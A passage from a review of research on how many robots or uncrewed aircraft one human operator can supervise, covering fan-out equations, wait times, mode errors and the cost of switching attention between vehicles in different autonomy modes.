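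The researchers used these measurements to predict how quickly one person could collect nine goals with three robots. They made predictions for four teams, ranging from three teleoperated robots to three in region-of-interest mode, at three levels of maze complexity. They assumed that operators would divide their time in whichever feasible way gave the best average performance.

Another 23 people ran six sessions each, which gave 9 to 15 results for each combination of team and maze. In general, teams with more region-of-interest robots finished sooner, as predicted. The predicted times were close to the actual times in the simple and moderately complex mazes, but in the most complex maze, teams with two or three teleoperated robots finished much sooner than predicted.

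In the hardest maze, the robots needed attention too often for operators to guide each one to its own goal in turn, as the model assumed they would. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the operators switched to a "zone defense". They spread the robots around the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored distant goals. This was possible because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the model assumed that each robot's task was independent of the others'.

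The model was still useful for choosing between teams. Crandall and colleagues found that it ranked them in almost the right order even where its predicted times were wrong. They also found that its errors came in situations where it predicted that two robots would do as well as three. In those situations the operator had too much to do. Elsewhere its predictions closely matched the results, but with so few results per combination, that is only moderate evidence for the model.

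The experiment recorded completion times but did not ask operators which mode each robot was in. The modes stayed fixed throughout a session, so operators could ignore a robot for a long time and still know its mode. If vehicles can change mode by themselves, the same strategy would leave operators most out of date about the modes of the vehicles they had chosen to ignore.

### How many vehicles people have managed

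*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared studies of one person controlling several aircraft or missiles. The most vehicles an operator controlled effectively ranged from one to 12. In every study, automation kept the vehicles stable in flight. The studies differed in who decided the route and who managed the mission.

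| Simulated vehicles | Route decisions | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, no aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small aircraft with an autopilot | Consent | Operator | 2 |
| Small aircraft with automatic alerts | Operator | Consent | 2 |
| Several aircraft | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Aircraft attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
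| Munitions searching an area | Automation alone | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automation alone | Consent | 12 |

The review also included a study of air traffic control, in which one controller handled 11 aircraft.

The numbers rise with automation, as the fan-out equation suggests, but they come from very different jobs. The missiles and munitions flew one way at high speed, which left little time or fuel for anything beyond choosing their goals. The studies had other purposes, and Cummings and colleagues assigned their levels of automation afterwards and describe them as approximate. Most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Except in the air traffic study, every team consisted of identical vehicles, so the range of one to 12 is weak evidence about heterogeneous teams.

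A single number can also mislead when all the vehicles are of one kind, because an operator might keep five aircraft working and still achieve less than with three. Cummings and colleagues describe a model, based on the air-defence simulation, that accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that operators would do best with two to four aircraft and significantly worse with more than about five.

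*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* cites a similar range from earlier work, three to 12 robots depending on autonomy and task. In its own experiment, operators had four, eight or 12 robots and either explored, found targets, or did both. Operators doing both tasks could not manage 12 robots.

Researchers still use such ratios, now with much longer neglect times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to step in while a single robot learned handling tasks. The most demanding task, which involved a test tube, needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds of operation, and the least demanding needed 21 seconds in 2,472. At these rates, ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time. This estimate is based on one robot, and *Reverse to Advance* notes that such averages put no limit on how many robots need help at once or how long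 they wait.

### What the models leave out

In the basic models a vehicle never waits, because the operator always returns before its neglect time runs out. Later models, including one from 2025, add the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention. Even these rely on the operator noticing when a vehicle's neglect time has run out, and more autonomy can make this harder. Goodrich and colleagues had 16 people guide one robot, which sometimes got stuck, while doing arithmetic. Without an alarm, people took significantly longer to notice that the robot was stuck when it was following waypoints than when they were steering it. The difference disappeared when a beep and a flashing icon alerted them.

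The models also fix each vehicle's mode before the mission. Crandall and colleagues describe searching combinations of teleoperation, waypoint following and path planning for the ones that work best together. Each combination has its own fixed times. If vehicles can change mode during the mission, a team that passes the feasibility test at the start can fail it a minute later. A careful designer would therefore check every combination the team could enter, which means 27 tests for three vehicles with three modes each.

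Olsen and Goodrich recognised that an operator of several robots must remember their states, interface modes and abilities, and that this limits fan-out. They expected this burden to lengthen interactions. But an operator who wrongly believes they know a vehicle's mode won't spend extra time checking it, so the error would not lengthen the interaction.

A team can therefore be within its fan-out limit while the operator's knowledge of the vehicles' modes is poor. If each vehicle has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, the equation allows exactly seven vehicles. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation of unseen mode changes, with each vehicle changing mode once every ten minutes on average, the operator has a chance of exp(−20 × 21/600), or about 50 per cent, of being right about all seven modes just after a visit.

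If a better autopilot doubled the neglect time to 240 seconds, the equation would give a limit of 13 vehicles. The operator would be no busier, but the chance of being right about all 13 modes would drop to 7 per cent. To keep that chance at 50 per cent, each vehicle could change mode no more than once every 37 minutes.

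## What it costs to misjudge when a vehicle needs attention

Operators sometimes get back to a vehicle late, and it performs below an acceptable level until they do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, called this delay wait time and added it to the fan-out equation. In their experiment, most of the delay arose because the operator didn't realise that a vehicle needed help. Misjudging a vehicle's mode can cause the same kind of delay, since the mode affects how soon the vehicle will need the operator.

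### Three kinds of wait

A vehicle's neglect time can end suddenly, as when an engine or a sensor fails, or gradually, as when its navigation system drifts until the vehicle is too far off course. If Aircraft 1, from the flooded-valley example, loses a sensor, the operator selects it, works out what is wrong and sends it a new route. The aircraft keeps performing badly until the route arrives. Cummings and Mitchell call this period the interaction wait. It can be very short when someone steers a vehicle by hand, because they correct it constantly, but long when they have to plan a new mission.

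If the ground vehicle gets stuck in the meantime, it has to wait until the operator has finished with Aircraft 1, a delay called a queue wait. Cummings and Mitchell assume that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, however quickly they switch between tasks, so a queue forms whenever two vehicles need help at the same time.

Aircraft 2 may also need help without the operator realising it. The time until they notice is a wait due to lost situation awareness, which Cummings and Mitchell thought could last from seconds to minutes. Operators can lose situation awareness when they have too much work, or when they have so little that they become bored and complacent.

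The interaction wait is already part of the interaction time, so the revised equation adds only the queue waits and the lost-awareness waits:

fan-out = neglect time/(interaction time + wait time) + 1

With a neglect time of 300 seconds, an interaction time of 50 seconds and no waiting, the equation gives 300/50 + 1 = 7 vehicles. If each vehicle also waits 50 seconds for attention, the result is 300/100 + 1 = 4.

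The change is easiest to justify for lost awareness. Suppose the operator sits idle for 50 seconds before noticing each problem. Each vehicle's cycle then lasts 400 seconds, made up of 300 seconds of neglect, 50 of waiting and 50 of interaction. Each vehicle takes up 100 seconds of the operator's time per cycle, including the 50 wasted on waiting, so the operator can handle 400/100 = 4 vehicles.

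During a queue wait, however, the operator is working on another vehicle. Those seconds already count towards that vehicle's interaction time, so the equation counts them twice. Cummings and Mitchell intended the equation only to set a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not to predict the exact number. If most of the delay comes from queues, the limit may be too low.

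Wait time also depends on team size. A vehicle on its own never queues, and each extra vehicle tends to lengthen the queue for the others, so waits measured with four vehicles are a poor predictor of waits in a team of ten.

Queues can become a problem well before the operator runs out of time. The seven vehicles in the example would keep the operator busy 100 per cent of the time, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four vehicles would take up 57 per cent of the operator's time and five would take up 71 per cent, so a 70 per cent limit would allow only four, even without allowing for lost awareness.

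### An experiment with four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in their simulation of four aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft were identical and started with planned routes and targets. Operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated superior officer in a chat window. In three of the four conditions, they also had to give the commands to arm and fire.

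Twelve people took part. Nine were active-duty officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time. Three people worked at each of four levels of decision support.

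| Level | Help with the schedule |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of target and arrival times, with the next action expected of the operator |
| Passive | The same information as coloured timelines |
| Active | Timelines that highlight periods when several aircraft will need the operator at once, with suggested changes |
| Superactive | Timelines, with automatic arming and firing under management by exception |

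The researchers worked out the waits from mouse clicks and time-stamped records of what was on the screen.

| Kind of wait | What counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Time from selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Time an aircraft waited while the operator finished with another and then came straight to it | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
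| Lost awareness | Time an aircraft needed help while the operator was inactive | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

These figures are probably totals for a session, since Cummings and Mitchell describe the waits as accumulating. If so, operators were inactive for about a seventh of the average session while an aircraft needed them. Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in sessions with seven events and 72 per cent in those with 13.

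Interaction waits were shorter at the active and superactive levels of support than at the other two. The number of events had a significant effect on lost awareness, but the level of support had no significant overall effect. Queue waits and lost-awareness waits were significantly longer in the sessions with more replanning.

In the busier session, users at the active level lost significantly more time to lapses in awareness than those at the superactive level. Cummings and Mitchell had expected them to lose little, because they would be constantly involved with the aircraft. When these users had no specific task, they kept trying to remove the busy periods the software predicted by asking to change when aircraft were due at their targets. The software handled one conflict at a time, so fixing one sometimes created another. Large queues then formed late in the session, when several difficult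 replanning problems came up.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their equation, the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent at the superactive level, the most automated of the four levels of support, and by up to 67 per cent at the others. At the active level, the operators were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

With only three people at each level, one unusually inattentive person could account for much of a difference between levels. The finding that lost awareness caused a large share of the waiting is more reliable, because it draws on all 12 people. The capacity figures don't test the equation, because adding any waiting time to its denominator lowers the result, and nobody supervised three or six aircraft to see which prediction was closer.

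The experiment did not measure mode awareness either. It recorded that an operator was inactive but not what they believed. In one common case, operators forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft loitering. The aircraft could leave its loiter pattern only on the operator's command, so an operator who expected it to move on by itself would have made a mode error. But the record would have been the same if the operator had just forgotten about the target, or had noticed the problem and was still thinking about it.

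### Deciding which vehicle to help first

If several vehicles are known to need help, the operator can reduce the harm by helping them in the right order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) covers a similar problem, in which software agents share one person who answers their questions. The best rule is to answer the most important question first when only the person can supply the answers, each answer takes the same time and the agents have no other work to do. The same reasoning applies to vehicles. If two vehicles each need 50 seconds of help, and waiting does three times as much harm per second to one of them, helping that one first rather than second cuts the total harm from waiting in the queue by two-thirds.

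An operator who mistakes the vehicles' modes can attend to them in the wrong order. Suppose Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2 each show a new route at the same moment. Aircraft 1 is in waypoint mode and will wait for an answer, but Aircraft 2 is in self-routing mode and will take its new route after 20 seconds. If the operator mixes up the two modes and spends 30 seconds on Aircraft 1 first, they will be too late to veto Aircraft 2's route, even though they knew both aircraft needed attention.

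Queues can form even when the operator has plenty of spare time. *Reverse to Advance* estimates a highest workload of about 31 per cent, for ten robots. If robots needed help at random moments, roughly a quarter of their calls at that workload would come while the operator was helping another robot. The paper suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that is waiting, but its experiments did not test this.

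Scheduling can't help a vehicle if neither the operator nor the system detects that it needs attention. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators, such as supervisors of pavement delivery robots, who watch camera feeds for long periods, either continuously or in response to alerts. It cites earlier research in which the way a robot presented its autonomy affected the operator's situation awareness.

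### How long the operator thinks a vehicle can manage

Cummings and Mitchell's equation uses delays that researchers have already measured, while a newer model includes the judgement that can cause them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes how long a robot can work by itself with how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out. As the gap between the two times grows, the number of robots a person keeps working falls further below that limit.

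A simple calculation, separate from the equations of Perkins and colleagues, shows how a wrong estimate in either direction can have this effect. Suppose an operator has seven vehicles. Each can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of interaction, during which it keeps working. The operator plans to return to each vehicle when they think its time alone will run out.

| Operator's estimate | What happens | Average number working |
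|---|---|---|
| 60 s | The operator has time for only four vehicles and leaves the other three idle | 4 |
| 120 s | The operator returns to each vehicle just in time | 7 |
| 240 s | Each vehicle works for 140 seconds in every 260 | 3.8 |

With the low estimate, the operator is busy all the time, mostly with unnecessary visits. With the high estimate, the operator is busy only 54 per cent of the time, but about three vehicles stand idle on average.

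Researchers can't easily observe how long a robot could have worked alone, because people often return to it before it stops, as Olsen and Wood found in their maze experiments. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulated escape rooms that address this problem. In the first, a player sends robots to collect keys and take them to locks. The time limit is too short to finish with one robot, so the player has to leave some working while directing others.

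While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. The player can't watch what it does after that, because the overall map shows only a path projected from the estimate. A timer counts down from the same estimate. The robots travel in straight lines at known speeds, so the researchers can calculate how long each one could actually have worked. They also record how many robots are active each second.

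The second escape room adds walls, other traffic, and robots that can plan paths, search rooms and carry out a list of tasks. In some trials the robots send messages, for example when they have no task or must change route. If the player interrupts a robot, the researchers add the time it has already worked to the expected time for the rest of its path. They warn that this estimate may need correcting if heavy traffic often forces robots to reroute.

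*Fan-Out Revisited* tested the new model against the two most common older models. Both overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found the same advantage in a new test domain where the surroundings and the robots' behaviour were more uncertain. Once the researchers had calibrated for measurement error, the new model also had an upper bound, which the older models lacked.

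In a dissertation based on three experiments, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes that fan-out depends on how well people's attention matches the robots' ability, not on autonomy alone. A robot that can work alone for longer is therefore of limited use if its operator keeps checking it as often as before. Perkins also found that large teams needed group commands, but these made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual robots.

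The three experiments support the model more strongly than one would, but overlapping teams did all of this work. Tests by other groups, with real vehicles, would be better evidence that the model works outside the laboratory.

### How a mode error becomes a delay

The escape-room robots don't switch between autonomy modes, so applying these results to mode errors is an inference. But if an operator uses the mode they think a vehicle is in to judge how long they can leave it unattended, they will usually misjudge that time if they have the mode wrong.

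In the earlier team of three vehicles, aircraft A could be left alone for 120 seconds at a time. Once it lost its satellite signal, it could be left for only 25 seconds. An operator who missed the change and came back after 120 seconds would be 95 seconds late. A countdown timer like the one in the escape room wouldn't help, because it would start from the operator's estimate of 120 seconds.

The delay is 95 seconds only if the signal fails just as the operator leaves. If it fails t seconds later and the aircraft can then manage for another 25 seconds, the delay is 95 − t seconds, or zero if t is more than 95. If the failure is equally likely at any time during the 120 seconds, the average delay is 95²/(2 × 120), or about 38 seconds.

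The delay can recur if the operator comes back and still doesn't notice the new mode. They might see that A is off course, put it back on its route and leave it for another 120 seconds. Each cycle then consists of 25 seconds of acceptable flight, 95 seconds of waiting and 20 seconds of interaction. Even if the interaction counts as acceptable flight, A performs acceptably for only 45 of every 140 seconds, or 32 per cent of the time. An operator who overlooks the mode during a visit can therefore lose more acceptable flight time than one who only fails to notice the change when it happens.

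Cummings and Mitchell's equation gives a rough way to separate the cost of the new mode from the cost of not knowing about it. For a team made up entirely of aircraft like A, the figures are:

| Situation | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal working | 120/20 + 1 | 7 |
| Signal lost, and the operator knows | 25/20 + 1 | 2.25 |
| Signal lost, but the operator returns 95 s late each time | 25/(20 + 95) + 1 | 1.2 |

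Most of the loss comes from the new mode itself, so better operator knowledge could raise the figure only from 1.2 to 2.25, not back to seven. The 1.2 figure is a worst case because it assumes that the operator makes the same mistake with every aircraft on every visit and gets nothing else done during the delay.

An operator who expects A to be safe for two minutes will probably spend that time on B and C. An experiment that followed Cummings and Mitchell's method might then not count the delay in attending to A as lost awareness, because it would count only periods when the operator was inactive. It might not count the delay as a queue wait either, unless the operator happened to go straight to A after finishing with another vehicle that needed help. Such measurements could therefore underestimate the delays that mode errors cause in a busy team.

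### Checking too often

Operators can also return to a vehicle sooner than they need to. Suppose A regains its satellite signal but the operator doesn't notice. They will keep returning after 25 seconds to an aircraft that could now fly alone for 120. If each visit still takes 20 seconds, A will use 44 per cent of the operator's time instead of 14 per cent, and all three vehicles together will use 79 per cent instead of 49.

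Underestimating A's neglect time does little harm to A, but it leaves less time for B and C. The visits to A may take less than 20 seconds if the operator can quickly see that nothing is wrong. The operator also has a chance to read the correct mode every 45 seconds, compared with every 140 seconds for an operator who overestimates A's neglect time. Overestimates are therefore likely to last longer, as well as causing longer delays.

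The standard fan-out equation leaves out unnecessary visits. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, pointed out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the equation assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next according to how well each is performing and never responds to a false alarm.

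An operator who knows a vehicle's mode may still check the vehicle too often because they don't trust it. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023), which describes a system for controlling robots through a voice assistant, distinguishes direct interaction time from indirect interaction time, which depends on trust. A less trusting person keeps attending to the robot after telling it to work independently. For example, if an aircraft has a neglect time of 120 seconds and needs 20 seconds of interaction, an operator who watches it for 10 seconds after each command will spend 30 seconds of every 140 on it. The operator can then handle at most four such aircraft instead of seven.

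*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fitted a model to data from people who supervised a robot while doing another task. Robot failures reduced their trust, and when trust was low, they tended to interrupt the robot more, paid less attention to the other task and did worse at it. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people monitor and interrupt a robot less as they come to trust it, so a long period without trouble could make an operator slower to notice that a vehicle has changed mode.

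One missed mode change might therefore lead an operator to make both mistakes in turn. If they return to A 95 seconds late and find it far off course, they may blame the aircraft without realising they were wrong about its mode. They may then keep checking A every few seconds, even after it has regained its signal, while B and C wait.

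## The cost of moving attention between vehicles in different modes

An operator who knows which vehicle needs help still can't help it immediately. They first have to stop thinking about the last vehicle and work out what the next one is doing. Researchers call the extra time and mistakes the switch cost. Since 2005, experiments have compared switches between tasks, between game strategies and between robots. They provide much less evidence about switches between vehicles in different modes, where there are good reasons to expect a higher switch cost.

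### What happens in a switch

Suppose the operator in the flooded valley has been steering the ground vehicle by hand and turns to Aircraft 2, which is choosing its own route. They have to leave the ground vehicle, perhaps with a mental note of where it was heading, and recall or look up Aircraft 2's task and mode. Then they have to adopt the rules for that mode. Doing nothing was safe with the ground vehicle because it just stops, but if they do nothing about Aircraft 2 for 20 seconds, they accept any new route it has displayed.

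Much of the work of switching between vehicles is the same whatever modes they are in. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) describes this work in a search-and-rescue simulation. After spotting a victim in a small camera picture, the operator selected the robot, found it on the map by matching a border colour or a number, and used landmarks and its recent movement to work out which way it and its camera were facing. Sometimes the easiest way to work out the direction was to drive the robot a little and watch the map.

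Moving attention between vehicles should be harder when they are in different modes. If both are in waypoint mode, the operator can keep using the same rules and update only the details. If the next vehicle is in another mode, the operator must also set aside rules they were using a few seconds ago. Chen and colleagues report that in basic research people are consistently slower and make more errors after switching tasks, and that a cue or a chance to prepare may reduce these effects.

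Changing the mode of a single system can also impair the operator's performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) describes "hand-over" costs when a person takes, gives up or resumes manual control, and *What to Automate* (2013) warns that altering the level of automation can temporarily worsen performance. An operator who turns from a self-routing aircraft to a hand-steered vehicle also takes up manual control, even though neither vehicle has changed mode.

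To isolate the effect of a mode difference, a researcher would measure how long operators take and how many errors they make when switching to a vehicle in a different mode, then subtract the figures for similar switches to a vehicle in the same mode. Errors have to be included because an operator who doesn't realise that the modes differ will keep applying the previous vehicle's rules, and may switch quickly but give the wrong first command.

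### Switch costs in the feasibility test

Crandall and colleagues noted that a robot's performance may keep falling while the returning operator works out what is going on, so the operator has to start switching back before the neglect time runs out. They estimated the switch cost of each control mode from how long performance took to start rising substantially. They cautioned that the estimate might not always be accurate and left further study to others.

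In 2005, Goodrich, Quigley and Cosenzo studied switch costs for an operator who has to analyse video from each of several robots. They extended the feasibility test, which checks whether each robot can be left alone while the operator attends to the others, to cases where switching takes too much time to ignore. They then showed that switch costs can be high and differ between tasks.

A simple version for identical vehicles shows the effect. Let S be the switch cost in seconds. In one round of N vehicles, the operator makes N switches, and each vehicle has to last through all of them as well as the interactions with the other N − 1 vehicles:

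NT ≥ (N − 1) × IT + N × S

This rearranges to N ≤ (NT + IT)/(IT + S). With the earlier neglect time of 120 seconds and interaction time of 20 seconds, a switching time of 5 seconds lowers the limit from seven vehicles to 140/25 = 5.6, so the operator can handle at most five.

The interaction time in this formula must exclude the switch cost. Crandall and colleagues timed people who had just switched from another robot or from arithmetic, so their interaction times already include some of that cost, and adding S would count that part twice.

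If the time to switch between vehicles depends on whether their modes match, a mode change in one vehicle can make the operator late in reaching another. Take the earlier team of aircraft A and B, which each need 20 seconds of interaction, and ground vehicle C, which can be left alone for 60 seconds. Suppose that a switch takes 4 seconds between vehicles in the same mode and 8 seconds between vehicles in different modes. These figures are invented.

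| Modes | Switching time per round | Time C is left alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B match; C differs | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 s | 60 s |
| All three differ | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 s | 64 s |

When A moves to a third mode, C is 4 seconds late in every round, even if A's neglect and interaction times stay the same.

The order in which an operator visits vehicles can also affect switching time. With two vehicles in waypoint mode and two in self-routing, an operator who alternates between modes spends 32 seconds per round on switching. Visiting both waypoint vehicles and then both self-routing ones cuts this to 24 seconds. The saving is worthwhile only if no vehicle in the other pair needs help urgently.

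### Switching tasks and strategies in a robot game

Two experiments with simulated robot games compared kinds of switches more directly. Chen and colleagues describe the earlier one, which Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman published in 2006. Players commanded a team of robots in a game called RoboFlag. Switching tasks slowed their responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved, and so did switching between attack and defence. In the example above, a delay of that size would be enough to reduce the limit from seven vehicles to five.

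Some players had an interface that let them either start a fixed sequence of automated actions or send robots from waypoint to waypoint. Missions took less time with this interface, even though players still switched tasks and strategies. This doesn't show that each switch took less time, because players may have saved time between switches by using the automated sequence when it suited the situation and waypoints when it didn't.

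Switching strategy resembles switching mode in one respect, because the player must respond differently to the same event, such as an approaching opponent, in defence than in attack. But a new strategy changes what the player wants, whereas a new mode changes what the vehicle will do. The player also always knows which strategy they have chosen.

In 2010 Squire and Parasuraman had people supervise either four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People were faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch, and switching took longer at a high level of automation than at a low one. The number of robots did not affect how much time switching added.

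The result for automation matters most here, because designers usually raise the level of automation to free the operator's time. One possible explanation is that a command at a high level sets off a longer sequence of actions, so the operator has more to think through before giving it. Another is that the operator has been less involved with the robots and has more to catch up on. Either way, the switch cost would use up some of the time the automation saved.

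A larger team can still require more switching time overall, even if each switch takes the same time, because the operator may have to switch more often. At 5 seconds per switch, going once round eight vehicles takes 40 seconds of switching, compared with 20 for four. Players chose when to switch and may have done so when the game had become harder, which would make switches look more disruptive than they were.

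### When interruptions made little difference

*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect of interruptions on performance. In the study, 39 people with no experience of robot monitoring watched recorded video from either four or nine mobile robots indoors. When a robot stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side without advancing, participants had to select it and report the fault.

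Each person monitored for two minutes under each of three conditions. In one, nothing interrupted them. In the other two, a notice appeared after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring, and they had to either answer questions about a possibly faulty robot or copy out a short message.

The interruptions did not significantly change the share of faults people reported or how quickly they reported them. The number of robots strongly affected both. Interruptions did raise people's workload ratings on a standard questionnaire, and copying messages raised them more than answering questions about robots. On a 20-point scale, people rated switching to the messages about 3 points harder than switching to the robot questions. They also rated returning to the monitoring task harder after the messages, by a similar amount.

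This is only weak evidence against a switch cost. If a fault began during an interruption, the researchers started timing the response when the person returned to monitoring. The measure therefore excluded the time the robot had already waited, although it included any time the person needed to reorient. It also averaged in faults that began long after an interruption, when any effect of switching would have worn off. With about 20 people in each group and only a few interruptions per session, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

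Dahiya and colleagues also suggest that monitoring needed only a short working memory, because people could spot a fault from the robots' current behaviour. Someone who has just sat down can see that something is wrong with a circling robot. By contrast, an aircraft flying a new route looks the same whether the operator approved the route in waypoint mode or failed to veto it in self-routing mode, so an operator returning to that aircraft has to know its mode and what they last told it to do.

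In an earlier missile-control experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Cummings (2004) found the opposite. Instant messages reduced people's situation awareness when they returned to the main task. Chen and colleagues add that interruptions are most disruptive while someone is forming a plan or judging its outcome. The people watching for faulty robots did little of either.

### Telling the operator which robot to help next

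If choosing a vehicle is part of the switch cost, software could reduce that cost by choosing for the operator. In two experiments, first published in 2011 and 2012, Lewis and colleagues tested whether a system could direct people to a particular robot without making them less efficient.

In both experiments, simulated robots followed waypoints through an office building while the operator looked for victims in their camera images. At set points a robot failed, and the operator had to drive it by hand to its next waypoint, where it resumed driving itself. None of the participants had controlled robots before.

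The first experiment used six robots. The data came from 30 people, who each did three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms. In another, a panel showed the status of every robot, including whether it was running on its own or under manual control. In the third, the panel showed one failed robot at a time, in the order of failure, and people had to deal with it before they could see the next. All the repairs were equally difficult, so the order should not have mattered and the two alarm systems should have worked equally well.

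| Total delay per session | No alarms | All alarms | One alarm at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a robot's failure to the operator selecting it | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| From a victim coming into view to the operator selecting that robot | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |

These delays are totals across robots, so they can exceed the length of a session. People in the all-alarms condition selected failed robots significantly sooner than people in the no-alarm condition, and responded to victims significantly sooner than people in either other condition. The single alarm gave no significant advantage over no alarms on either measure. People found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

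The second experiment had 30 people, eight robots and four types of failure. A robot could get stuck, lose its camera picture, vanish from the map or respond to commands two to three seconds late. Lewis and colleagues timed ten other people repairing each type, then built an alarm system that always presented the quickest repair first. This order should reduce the average time robots are out of action. If one repair takes 20 seconds and another 60, doing the short one first gets the robots working after 20 and 80 seconds, an average of 50, whereas doing the long one first takes 60 and 80 seconds, an average of 70.

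| Average per session | All alarms | Quickest repair first | Order of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim reports | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

People whom the software directed to the quickest repair first missed significantly fewer victims and were less frustrated than people who chose for themselves, but they repaired only about as many robots. The theory predicted that they would repair the most, assuming software could direct attention without hurting performance.

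Lewis and colleagues interpret the time from selecting a robot to marking a victim as a sign of situation awareness, and suggest that people may lose awareness when they can't choose where to look next. Their results are inconsistent, because in the first experiment people took longest to mark a victim when they had all the alarms (17.6 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds without any), but the summary of the two experiments reports the opposite.

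Distance was another possible explanation. A system might send people to the far side of the building, where nothing looked familiar, while people choosing for themselves might pick a robot nearby. Later in 2014, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the straight-line distance between each robot that people selected and the previous one. In the first experiment, the average distance differed by less than 2 per cent between the all-alarms and one-at-a-time conditions. The second experiment also showed no significant difference. Straight-line distance is a rough guide in a building full of rooms, since two robots on either side of a wall are close together but have different views. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the disappointing results remained unexplained.

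People shown a single alarm also learned nothing about the rest of the team, so they couldn't prepare for the next robot while finishing with the present one, as someone who sees all the alarms can. Such preparation may reduce switch costs.

The types of failure in the second experiment are partly comparable to modes. An operator has to drive a robot with delayed controls differently from one with a frozen camera picture, so moving between them means changing the rules for control. Lewis and colleagues suggest that putting the quickest repairs first helped because it grouped similar failures, which let people reuse the same method. Grouping vehicles by mode might help for the same reason. But the system also gave people shorter repairs, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from grouping.

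### Using the switch to inform the operator

The Air Force Research Laboratory instead made the switch between vehicles longer. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a test of three ways to move between the camera views of two widely separated aircraft.

| Transition | What the operator saw |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The new camera picture replaced the old one |
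| Automatic | The view rose out of the first scene for half a second, showed the area around the second aircraft for 2 seconds, then took 5 seconds to descend to the new camera view |
| Semi-automatic | The view rose in the same way to about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft, where the operator could look around with a joystick and press a button to start the 5-second descent |

In the two gradual versions, the real video faded into matching computer-generated scenery, then back to real video at the end. Although the automatic version delayed the new picture by seven and a half seconds, the results supported the idea that a gradual transition helps people better decide where to move the camera once they arrive. The results also supported letting the operator control the high-level view, though Ruff and Calhoun thought a longer automatic pause at that view might work as well.

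The few seconds before an operator can act can be used to tell them what they need to know. A designer who tried only to minimise switching time would have chosen the immediate version and lost that chance. *What happened while I was away?* proposes using visual transitions, like those in films and video games, to show the state of the next robot as the operator switches to it. The same technique could show a vehicle's mode and any change since the operator's last visit. The Air Force test showed people terrain, so the benefits seen there may not carry over to mode information.

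### Has anyone isolated the cost of a mode difference?

None of these experiments compared a switch between vehicles in the same mode with an otherwise similar switch between vehicles in different modes.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Where modes came in |
|---|---|---|
| Goodrich, Quigley and Cosenzo | Switches involving different tasks | Not part of the comparison |
| Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman | Tasks, strategies and interfaces | Some players could choose how to control robots |
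| Squire and Parasuraman | Repeated and changed tasks, levels of automation, team sizes | The level varied, but not as a difference between vehicles |
| Dahiya and colleagues | Types of interruption and team sizes | Participants did not control the robots |
| Lewis and colleagues | Alarm systems | Every repair required manual control, whichever system people had |
| Ruff and Calhoun | Transitions between camera views | Not part of the comparison |

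Ruff and Calhoun also report experiments in which people worked faster when two successive tasks had similar levels of automation, but the level of automation varied between tasks rather than between vehicles.

The three-robot experiment by Crandall and colleagues gives an indirect clue, because two of its four teams mixed modes. The researchers predicted each team's completion time from measurements of people who switched between a robot and either arithmetic or a second robot in the same mode. Those measurements did not include any extra time needed to switch between robots in different modes. If that extra time were large, the mixed teams should have taken longer than predicted.

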